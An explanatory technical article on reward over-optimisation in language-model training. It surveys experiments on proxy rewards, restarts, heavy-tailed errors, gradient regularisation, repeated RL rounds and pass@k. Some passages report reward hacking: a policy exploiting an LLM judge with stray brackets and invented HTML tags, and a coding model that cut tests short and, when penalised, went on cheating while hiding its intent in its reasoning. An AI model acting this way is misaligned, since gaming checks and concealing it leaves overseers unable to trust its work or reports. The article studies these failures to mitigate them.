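Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score. KL divergence is therefore a good measure of progress within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. A change to the policy can increase KL without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Ending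 closer to the starting model therefore doesn't show that a restart is safer than a long run.

The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies and with more training data, although a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

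The KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so adding it worked much like ending the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model is a learned reward model of the same general kind as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. Shared mistakes don't show up as a gap between the two scores, and more data would not remove this weakness. The experiment also leaves out the difference between what people label as good and what they really want. The measured damage may therefore be smaller than the damage in practice.

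### What later measurements add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. In their theoretical model the answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. If the proxy's training data contain M comparisons and the policy may move K nats from its starting point, the gain in true reward is at most

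σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to any one prompt. Suppose pM is 1,000. The data then set the limit once K exceeds 7.6 nats, and no search, however strong, can gain more than 3.9σ on average. Doubling that ceiling would require pM to be about 8 trillion.

They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the proxy was used to select from up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts. The peak gold score rose in a nearly straight line with √(log M), which explained 99.2% of its variation for the smallest proxy. A line in log M fit almost as well (99.0%), while √M and M fit much worse (80.3% and 57.1%). The data clearly show diminishing returns, but for the smallest proxy they don't determine the exact formula. For the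 larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's.

This extends the older curves without replacing them. The theoretical bound levels off at high K and never falls, so it explains a ceiling but not the decline after the peak. Aouad and colleagues also used the proxy score only to select or reweight answers sampled from the starting policy. They did not train a policy, and training is how a model comes to write answers it would almost never have written before.

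Over-optimisation also occurs with methods other than PPO and best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also treats over-optimisation as a problem that persists across methods.

The curve for reinforcement learning predicts that keeping the reward fixed gives up some gain. Covering the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a freshly trained reward model at each stage, would add β·d·log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. They did not test it, but Wolf and colleagues have since run a four-round study.

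### Choosing among restarts is also optimisation

A team that fine-tunes ten times and keeps the run with the highest proxy score is doing best-of-n with n = 10. The same statistics apply, although the candidates are whole policies instead of answers.

As in the earlier example of a proxy with independent, normally distributed errors, half of the winner's lead is error if true value and error have the same spread. If each has a variance of 1, the proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2. The best of ten is then on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a lead of about 2.2. The table gives the average gain over a single run for other numbers of restarts.

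| Runs | Winner's lead in proxy score | Winner's gain in true value | Gain if true value were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More restarts still help under these assumptions, although the gap between the measured gain and the true gain also grows. Gao and colleagues give the general rule that the true share of the lead is the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the variances of the true value and the error. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true value, only a fifth of the lead is real.

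Selecting by proxy score may work poorly for reruns from one pretrained checkpoint. These runs often reach nearly the same solution, so their true values may differ very little, while the proxy's errors may still vary widely. If the true values had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors one of 1, the best of ten runs by proxy score would beat the average run by 1.57 in proxy score but only 0.06 in true value, so almost all of its lead would be error.

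A second reward model can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. Averaging two such models halves the error variance, and in the example with equal variances this raises the true gain from ten runs from 1.09 to 1.26. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. If every run exploits the same flaw to the same degree, the flaw doesn't affect the ranking, and the selected run still exploits it.

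Independent normal errors can't explain why the curve falls, because with such errors the true value always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length and keep rewarding it even when extra length no longer helped.

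### When a few errors are enormous

The result also depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with independent errors of this kind, selection can leave no true gain at all. (The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

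A small example shows why. Half of all answers have true value +1 and half have −1, and the proxy adds an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. Suppose we keep only answers with a proxy score above 3. A good answer then needs an error above 2, which has probability 1/4, and a bad one needs an error above 4, which has probability 1/16, so 80% of the answers we keep are good. If we raise the threshold to 100, the required errors are 99 and 101. These are almost equally likely, so only 51% of the answers we keep are good, barely more than the 50% before selection. If the error instead exceeded x with probability e^(−x), 88% of the answers we keep would be good at any threshold above 1.

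Kwa and colleagues prove the general case under somewhat stronger conditions, one of which is that the true value has a much lighter tail than the error. Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected answers returns to the average before selection as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected answers instead grows without bound.

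A KL penalty does not rule this out. Suppose a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², so that its average is 2. A policy that raises the chance of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand has an average reward of about 4, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.006 nats. By comparison, picking the better of two samples gives a divergence of 0.19 nats. A policy can therefore collect a very large proxy reward through rare, extreme errors while behaving normally almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist, but their result doesn't imply that training will find them.

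They also looked for heavy tails in real reward models and mostly found none. The scores that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores on random token strings were ambiguous. An adversarial search found high-scoring strings, but they were so improbable that producing one of them 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.03. A more powerful search might have found something worse.

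If the errors have light tails, the theorems seem to imply that over-optimisation shouldn't happen, yet Gao and colleagues measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent. In their example, the true value is normal with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds a normal error with variance 4. The proxy is unbiased for every true value, and neither the true value nor the error has a heavy tail. Even so, the average true value of the highest-scoring answers tends to zero as selection gets stricter, because mediocre answers with large positive errors come to outnumber excellent ones among them.

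A whole run can also have an extreme error. Suppose each restart has a 5% chance of finding an exploit that raises its proxy score far above those of runs without one. The chance that at least one run finds such an exploit is 40% with ten restarts and 92% with fifty. If any run does, selection by proxy score picks an exploiting run. Restarts are attractive when a good region is hard to find because they raise the chance of finding it, but they raise the chance of finding a rare exploit in the same way.

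### Are sharp peaks less trustworthy?

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose sharpness as a warning sign that doesn't require the true reward. A maximum of expected proxy reward is sharp if a small change in the weights loses much of that reward, and flat if it loses little. They argue that the proxy tends to be wrong at sharp maxima.

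If small changes in the weights barely lower the expected proxy reward, then small changes in the answers barely lower it either, and the policy will seldom produce two similar answers with very different proxy scores. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, a large difference in their proxy scores must be a mistake. For example, if the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.5, people would choose the better one at most 62% of the time under the usual model of preferences, but proxy scores that differ by more than 2 imply a rate above 88%. The more often a policy produces such pairs, the less accurate the proxy must be on its answers.

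The proof needs strong assumptions. It treats answers as points in a continuous space, which the policy draws from a normal distribution of fixed spread around an average answer. The proxy has to be smooth, and the true reward can't change faster than a fixed rate. But language models choose discrete tokens, and it is hard to say what distance between two texts should mean. In mathematics, one wrong digit can make a right answer wrong, so two similar texts may deserve very different scores. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but they concede that correctness in reasoning tasks may still violate the limit on how fast the true reward can change.

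They also acknowledge that a proxy could be wrong over a wide, flat region. A judge that always scored longer answers higher might be an example, since small changes would barely affect the score. Their theory does not show that avoiding sharp maxima would keep a policy out of such a region. Preferring flat maxima might even lead it there, and the gradient would not reveal the error.

The clearest demonstration is a run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policy was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acted as judge, scoring each answer from 1 to 5. Although the judge was given the correct solution, the policy learned to get undeserved high scores by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose steeply, while true accuracy on test problems peaked early and then collapsed. The gradient's *norm* (its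 length) increased when the policy began exploiting the judge.

An increase at the same moment might be a coincidence, so experiments that keep the gradient small during training are more informative. Gradient regularisation does this by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the reward. At each update, the trainer computes the gradient, shifts the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes it again from the same answers. The difference between the two gradients gives the direction that reduces the norm. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

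The table gives true performance in percent. For instruction following, this is how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. The same model also supplied the preferences for training the reward model. For GSM8K, true performance is accuracy on test problems.

| Task and proxy | Policy size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
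|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

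Gradient regularisation came first in every row. Its advantage was largest with the judge, which was the easiest proxy to exploit. The KL penalty also kept the larger model from collapsing completely. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that the penalty works like early stopping, since stopping early greatly helps a run that would otherwise collapse.

These results are good for a method that needs little compute, but the models were small and only some of the experiments used several seeds. The results support the method better than the explanation for it. Even with a rule-based reward on a harder set of problems (MATH), gradient regularisation raised final accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without it, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after step 250, while accuracy on the easiest kept improving. Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking. It could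 equally be a side effect of shared weights, where learning one kind of problem disturbs another, in which case the benefit would have little to do with an inaccurate proxy.

A small gradient norm doesn't guarantee that a policy is good either, since plateaus have one too. The norm is most informative when it rises along with the proxy score within a single run. In their separate experiments with reference resets, a smaller gradient norm was also linked to a more accurate proxy. They did not test flatness as a way to choose among restarts. It might be a useful second criterion alongside the proxy score, since the highest of many peaks could well be sharp.

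### Small changes in the reward, large changes in the policy

Sharpness describes what happens when the weights change and the reward stays the same. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines how far the best policy moves when the reward changes. Even an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make a completely different policy the best one.

If two answers tie for the highest reward, a policy that always gives the first is optimal. But if the second answer's reward rises by a millionth of a point, the only optimal policy is to always give the second. Xu proves this for tasks with many steps, where a policy picks one token after another. The *value* of the best policy changes by at most the size of the change in reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ (below 1) is the weight on the reward one step later, but no such bound applies to the policy itself. If the best policy spreads its choices evenly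 over m tied options and one of them gets a tiny bonus, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to that option, which is three quarters when there are four options.

Ties are common when the reward leaves something out. If only the final answer counts, sound reasoning gets the same reward as a lucky shortcut with an invented justification, even though the designers prefer sound reasoning. A slight bonus for brevity, or a quirk of the reward model, may then determine which of the two the best policy uses. A small bonus for the right behaviour can also break the tie in its favour.

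Xu proves that a bonus for *entropy*, or randomness in the policy's choices, removes the cliff. A KL penalty has a similar effect in the simplest case. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.01, the optimal policy with a penalty of strength β = 0.1 gives the better one 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.001, it gives the better one more than 99.99% of the time. A policy stabilized in this way keeps giving slightly worse answers.

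These theorems compare optimal policies, and real training stops well short of one. A tiny change in the reward can make a very different policy optimal, but it can't make a gradient run jump to that policy, and a fixed reward doesn't change during the run. This sensitivity matters more when designers patch the reward between runs, or train two reward models on slightly different data and expect similar policies from both. It also means that a flat proxy curve doesn't show that the policy has stopped changing. If many policies have almost the same proxy score, a run can drift among them without visible progress while its true reward may rise or fall.

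Xu applies the theory to a case that Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025. A model in training earned rewards on programming tasks when its code passed tests, and it learned to pass them without solving the tasks, for instance by making the program quit before all the tests had run. The developers could spot this because the model often stated the plan in its written reasoning. When they added a penalty for such reasoning, strong optimisation produced a model that still cheated but no longer wrote that it intended to. Xu interprets the penalty as breaking a tie between open and concealed cheating, which had earned the same reward because both passed the tests. The case shows that patching a reward can produce a worse policy, but it does not show that the switch was abrupt in the theorem's sense, because the penalty was not tiny.

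### When a stall limits harm

A run can stall on either side of the over-optimisation curve's peak. With the invented values from before (α = 1, β = 0.2), the gain in true reward peaks at 1.25, and it is 0.8 both for a search that stops at 1 nat, before the peak, and for one that stops at 16 nats, after it. The search that stops at 16 nats has the higher proxy score. Stronger search would raise the true reward of the policy at 1 nat but lower that of the policy at 16 nats.

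The experiments of Ackermann and colleagues contain an example of each. Under the judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, so the model would have been far better if the run had stalled at its first step. On instruction following, the smallest model began and ended training without regularisation at 12.8%, but reached 18.5% with gradient regularisation. Leaving that model unchanged would have missed a better policy without preventing any harm.

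Scoring a few saved checkpoints with a separate measure of the true reward distinguishes these cases. If the true reward was still rising when the proxy levelled off, stronger search is worth trying. If it had already started to fall, the best available policy is probably an earlier checkpoint, and restarts against the same proxy are likely to end up past the peak again. The check has to stay small, because a team that scores hundreds of checkpoints and keeps the best one is optimising against the check, which inflates the winner's score as in any best-of-n selection.

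A stall offers much less protection when the reward is a rule that accepts only correct answers, because the search has few errors in the reward to find. Restraining the search then mostly lowers performance. On GSM8K with the rule-based reward, the smallest model scored 44.2% with the KL penalty, about eight points below the run with no penalty.

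## Repeated rounds against a fixed checker: why gains shrink

A checker that compares each final answer with a known solution makes few errors that training can exploit, but progress against it still slows. In each round, GRPO trains on both accepted and rejected answers, while expert iteration trains only on accepted ones.

### Groups without a signal

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers to the same prompt. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G independent answers contains both successes and failures with probability

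1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

With p = 0.01 and G = 8, about 92% of groups contain no success (0.99^8 is 0.92), so they give no gradient from the reward. When the policy solves a prompt 99% of the time, about 92% of groups contain no failure, so they also give no gradient. The table shows the share of groups with mixed results.

| Chance of solving the prompt | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
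| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 47.4% |

Training moves prompts down this table. Suppose the policy solves half of its training prompts with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.01. At first, 53% of the groups of eight have mixed results. Once the policy solves the easier half 99% of the time, only 8% do. Average accuracy is now 50% and barely rising, although the checker is perfect and the policy is not at a local optimum. A KL penalty still acts on the groups with uniform results, where it provides the only gradient and moves the policy towards the reference policy.

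Larger groups help less than the table suggests. One group of 64 contains a success more often than one group of eight, but eight groups of eight use the same number of samples and are just as likely to contain a success. Another common approach is to discard uniform groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. With p = 0.01, this takes about 13 groups of eight to get one useful group. Expert iteration has a similar problem, because unsolved prompts add no training examples, and prompts that the model always solves add answers it would have written anyway.

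### Applying the same filter twice

Filtering also stops helping once the policy writes only answers that the checker accepts, because there is nothing left to remove. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer and training copies the accepted answers perfectly, the policy reaches this point after one round for any prompt with at least one accepted answer. Real training takes more rounds because it samples only some of the answers, copies them imperfectly, and changes the answers to one prompt when it trains on another.

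Graded scores don't have this limit. If each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), starting from the previous round's policy, ten rounds have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty. The policy keeps moving towards the highest-scoring answers, and the effect of any errors in the score grows too.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a filter can still contribute. Their *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. For example, if half of the answers are correct and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, then 60% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 10 percentage points. Training on the accepted answers should improve the model's accuracy by about the size of the gap, minus any loss from imitating them imperfectly.

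Four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters went through repeated rounds on GSM8K. Each model judged its own answers after writing out its reasoning. The gap was initially 4.1 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. It fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. On the harder MATH problems, the same drop took four rounds.

After the first round, the accuracy of the two smaller models rose by more than the gap. Song and colleagues traced the excess to formatting, as the models had learned to put the final answer where the scoring program checked for it. A large jump in accuracy after one round may therefore reflect little improvement in mathematical ability.

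The same experiments measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It rose for small k and fell for large k. When k equals the group size, pass@k is also the share of GRPO groups that contain a success, so if it falls on the training prompts, later rounds have fewer useful groups.

In these runs the checker changed along with the model, so a further test with a fixed checker is more relevant. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a loss at large k when the 72-billion-parameter model checked its answers, but not when they were checked against the known answers. Song and colleagues attribute the loss to questions on which the smaller model settles on a wrong answer that the larger one accepts.

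This can happen even after the gains have stopped. Suppose 30% of the answers to a question are correct, 30% are wrong but accepted by the checker, and 40% are wrong and rejected. After one round, the first two groups make up 50% each, and the checker accepts both. If every later round trains on a small random sample, their shares drift until only one group is left, and half the time it is the correct one. Over many such questions, average accuracy stays at 50%, but pass@k for large k falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

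### What changed from round to round

In a longer experiment, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *B-STAR* that a perfect checker does not prevent the loss at large k, contrary to what *Mind the Gap* suggests. They trained Mistral-7B on MATH for nine rounds of 500 steps, sampling 32 answers per problem, and tested two fixed rewards. One only compared the final answer with the known one. The other added the lowest step score from a process reward model, which rates every step of a solution.

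With answer matching alone, the variety of equations in the correct solutions dropped sharply, and pass@32 was 57.2%, compared with 60.8% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The step scores preserved variety and gave a pass@32 of 62.6%. Zeng and colleagues think filtering by the final answer favours uniform solutions, while the step scores select good solutions of several kinds. The difference from *Mind the Gap* may be due to the harder problems, the number of rounds or the model. Even with correct training labels, training can make the policy worse at unseen problems, because all problems share the same weights.

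They also measured how often the reward's highest-ranked answers were all correct. On MATH this rate kept rising, even as the model's ability to produce several different correct answers levelled off and then declined. They concluded that the bottleneck was the lack of new answers rather than the reward. The evidence is only moderate, because the rate also rises when the model writes more correct answers.

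New problems are one way to restore the signal. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) had no labels for most of their problems, so they treated the policy's most frequent answer to each problem as correct and trained the policy to prefer solutions that agreed with it. Llama-3.1-8B trained on new problems each round, and its accuracy on MATH rose from 55.0% to 55.9%, 56.6%, 57.0%, 57.4% and 57.8%. Mathstral-7B trained on the same problems each round, and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 67.8% and 68.6%, then fell to 68.2%.

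The contrast fits the idea that a fixed set of prompts stops providing useful training signal, but the comparison is not controlled, because the models and the problem sets both differed. Mathstral also started more than ten points higher. Jiao and colleagues repeated one set for Mathstral because the problems they gave Llama had not improved Mathstral, so new problems don't help every model. The difference between 68.6% and 68.2% is also within sampling error on a test of 5,000 problems. Llama's last three gains were also only 0.4 points each, though five gains in a row are more convincing than one.

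### Expert iteration and PPO from the same starting models

These studies started from models whose pretraining data are at least partly secret. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) instead pretrained their own models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on public data. The data included three sets of worked problems in recognisable formats: short programs from TinyGSM, programs in another style from OpenMathInstruct1, and prose solutions from OpenMathInstruct2. These formats let them see which habits from pretraining survived fine-tuning against exact answers on GSM8K.

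Under PPO, the 150-million-parameter model settled on one format within its first pass through the training problems, and its accuracy rose fastest as it did so. Pass@64 declined slightly towards the end. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some solutions in prose and pass@64 stayed stable, while first-attempt accuracy ended at about the same level.

PPO usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and PPO moved nearly all of them to TinyGSM. Another model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, began with a similar mixture. Its TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but PPO settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and the model's final accuracy was lower than the first model's. A policy can thus settle on a less accurate way of answering even when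 it often samples a better one at the start.

For expert iteration, Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training problem, removed duplicates among the correct ones and fine-tuned on the rest. Each round sampled answers from the latest model but restarted training from the original pretrained model. Expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO and shifted the formats only slightly. They attribute the small shift to these restarts. The comparison can't confirm this, because PPO also penalises wrong answers and updates the policy far more often. It does show that keeping more variety is not enough to produce a better model.

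In a more recent experiment, *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single problem, with one sampled answer per round and a reward of 1 or 0. On a GSM8K problem, the Llama model's chance of success rose from about 0.1 to 1 in around 200 rounds, while its accuracy on the MATH test set rose from about 2% to 40%. Both then levelled off. Once every sampled answer is correct, the expected gradient from the reward is zero, because an update can't make all the answers more likely at once.

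Sampling four answers per round made learning faster but did not raise the final test accuracy. Hu and colleagues also found that a problem the model solved less than 5% of the time could cause a sharp drop in test accuracy, and that subtracting the group's average, as GRPO does, made this less likely. The OLMo model learned its training problem without improving on the test. Llama started at only 2% accuracy, so much of its gain may be better formatting, as in the first round of *Mind the Gap*. Even so, the result is a clear example of training and test performance levelling off together when the model can learn nothing more from the prompts.

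### Sampling more widely

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. Zeng and colleagues found that a weak model needs a low temperature to get enough answers right, but as it improves during training, it needs a higher one to avoid repeating itself. Their method, B-STaR, tests several settings on 600 training problems before each round to choose the temperature and the reward threshold.

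It scores each setting by multiplying two fractions: the share of selected answers that are correct and distinct, and the number of such answers divided by a target, capped at 1. If the target is eight, selecting only two distinct correct answers scores 0.25, and so does selecting 64 answers of which 16 are correct and distinct. The score therefore discourages both tiny training sets and ones with many wrong or repeated answers.

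Over nine rounds, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.1. Accuracy on MATH reached 27.8% and pass@32 reached 67.2%, compared with 23.2% and 62.6% for the same training with fixed settings. With Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy advantage was only 1.4 points. B-STaR's own score also levelled off, at 0.673, 0.678 and 0.679 in the last three rounds, so better sampling delayed the slowdown but did not prevent it.

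An entropy bonus builds a preference for variety into the objective by rewarding randomness in the policy's choices. Evidence on whether higher entropy helps is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite three 2025 studies that attribute better exploration and performance to higher entropy, one that found lower entropy better, and one in which reducing entropy did not necessarily help.

The number of possible answers may explain part of this. Suppose one answer earns 1 and a million others earn 0. With an entropy bonus of strength α, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward. At α = 0.05 the correct answer gets 99.8% of the probability, but at α = 0.1 it gets only 2.2%. The bonus favours variety of any kind, and most possible texts are useless. The right strength therefore depends on the task, and a bonus that helps one run can harm another.

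There is better evidence that a rapid loss of entropy is harmful. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that only raised the probability of sampled answers. The method's entropy collapsed quickly, and its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 16.7%, compared with 21.4% for GRPO. This supports penalising wrong answers, which is different from rewarding variety.

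### Giving more weight to the best outcomes

The method that Jiang and colleagues propose changes what training maximises. Instead of the average reward, it uses

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · r)],

where E is the average over the policy's answers and β (unrelated to the KL penalty's β) sets the appetite for risk. When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward that the policy can obtain. For a prompt that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, the objective is 0.01 when β is near zero, 0.03 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 8. A small chance of success therefore counts for much more.

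In GRPO this only changes the number attached to each answer. If one answer in eight is correct, ordinary GRPO without rescaling gives it +0.875 and each of the others −0.125. With β = 2 these become +1.55 and −0.22. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets +0.06 instead of +0.125, and the wrong one gets −0.42 instead of −0.875. This shifts training effort from easy prompts to hard ones. But if all eight are wrong, every number is still zero, so the method only helps when at least one sampled answer is correct.

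Jiang and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a *bandit* problem, in which a policy chooses among 100 options, called arms, with fixed rewards. The best arm has a reward of 1.0, and the policy starts with most of its probability on an arm with a reward of 0.6. When the policy was trained on the average reward, its reward stayed at 0.6. With β of at least 4, the policy moved to the best arm.

An example with three arms shows the reason. The arms give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy picks them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 29.9%. The average reward is 0.42, so the middle arm is better than average and gains probability quickly. After one exact gradient step of size 1, the best arm's probability falls from 0.100% to 0.095%, because the middle arm's gain lowers it by more than its own high reward raises it. With β = 8 it still falls slightly, to 0.099%, and with β = 20 it rises to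 0.106%. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough β always raises the probability of the best arm in such a step. The required value depends on the policy and the rewards, so the threshold of 4 is specific to their example. They also prove that beyond some point a larger β makes the improvement smaller.

The policy in the bandit experiment was probably on a very long plateau, although they describe the arm worth 0.6 as a local optimum. That arm is a local optimum in their picture, which lays the arms side by side in two peaks, but a softmax policy has no neighbouring arms. Mei and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent on the average reward eventually finds the best answer when every answer has its own weight. In practice, a very long plateau stalls training just as a local optimum would, because training runs have a limited length.

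For language models, Jiang and colleagues compared the two objectives on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They recommend β = 2. The table gives averages in percent over six tests, with first-attempt accuracy before the slash and pass@32 after it.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-sensitive GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
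| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 rose by three to five points over GRPO, and first-attempt accuracy stayed the same or improved. Some other methods designed to raise pass@k did better on that measure, and some did worse. One reached 51.0% with the 7-billion-parameter model, but its first-attempt accuracy was lower, at 26.2%. Jiang and colleagues also found that 8% of the problems the GRPO-trained model never solved became solvable at least occasionally under the new objective, while the reverse happened for 3%. The new policy also sometimes failed on problems that the GRPO-trained model had always solved.

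### New starting points from old answers

Another remedy keeps the checker and changes the tasks. One version, exploratory iteration (ExIT), from *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025), stores answers from earlier in training and later gives the policy one of them to improve. A single problem can therefore supply many tasks, and a policy that can't solve a problem from scratch may still be able to repair a partial solution.

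ExIT prioritizes starting points whose last group of answers had a high reward variance. For a pass/fail reward with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.01 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. ExIT therefore draws most of its samples from starting points where rewards vary enough for GRPO to update the policy. The reward for an improvement step is the gain over the old answer, divided by the largest possible gain. Some steps prompt the model for a substantially different solution, and the full version also gives unusual answers more weight in the update.

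Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach tested ExIT on three kinds of task with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The scores below are for unseen tasks, averaged over three training runs, after the model had tried to improve its answer 16 times (four for tool use).

| Training | Mathematics | Tool use | Machine-learning engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 60.5 | 4.2 |
| GRPO | 18.7 | 73.5 | 48.0 |
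| GRPO with high-variance tasks replayed | 18.8 | 75.4 | 53.0 |
| Full ExIT | 20.4 | 76.4 | 58.6 |

Choosing tasks by variance alone made almost no difference on mathematics, and the engineering score varied too much between runs (standard deviation 9.7) to count as a clear gain. In tool use and engineering, the two domains where the researchers counted distinct tasks, this selection made the policy repeat a small number of tasks. Improvement steps restored much of the lost variety.

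The ExIT model's advantage in engineering came from better first answers rather than better revision, since further attempts added 8.4 points to its score and 9.1 to the GRPO model's. This suggests that a wider range of training tasks helps even when the model later has only one attempt. It also helped in a separate run, where a 7-billion-parameter model could not learn a data-science task about requests for free pizza by training on that task alone, but learned it when two other tasks were added. Sharing weights across tasks can therefore help a policy get past a plateau, though it can also disturb what the policy has learned.

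### New solutions or more reliable old ones?

When training raises accuracy on the first attempt, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. Researchers usually try to separate the two by comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, before and after training. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.001. Average first-attempt accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61%.

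Jiang and colleagues found this pattern with GRPO. They sampled 1,024 answers per problem on five competition tests, and three of the trained models did worse than before training when given more than 256 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did worse with far fewer attempts. Its average pass@32 fell from 27.9% to 21.0%, while its first-attempt accuracy rose from 9.9% to 11.8%. The single format that took over in *Echo Chamber* also looks like an existing habit that training selected.

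Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can produce new solutions. Under the risk-sensitive objective, the three models that had declined with GRPO did better than before training, even at large k. In *Echo Chamber*, training on GSM8K improved pass@64 on the much harder problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), although first-attempt accuracy there barely changed. *ProRL* (2025), which trained for longer and reset the reference policy during training, also claims that reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve.

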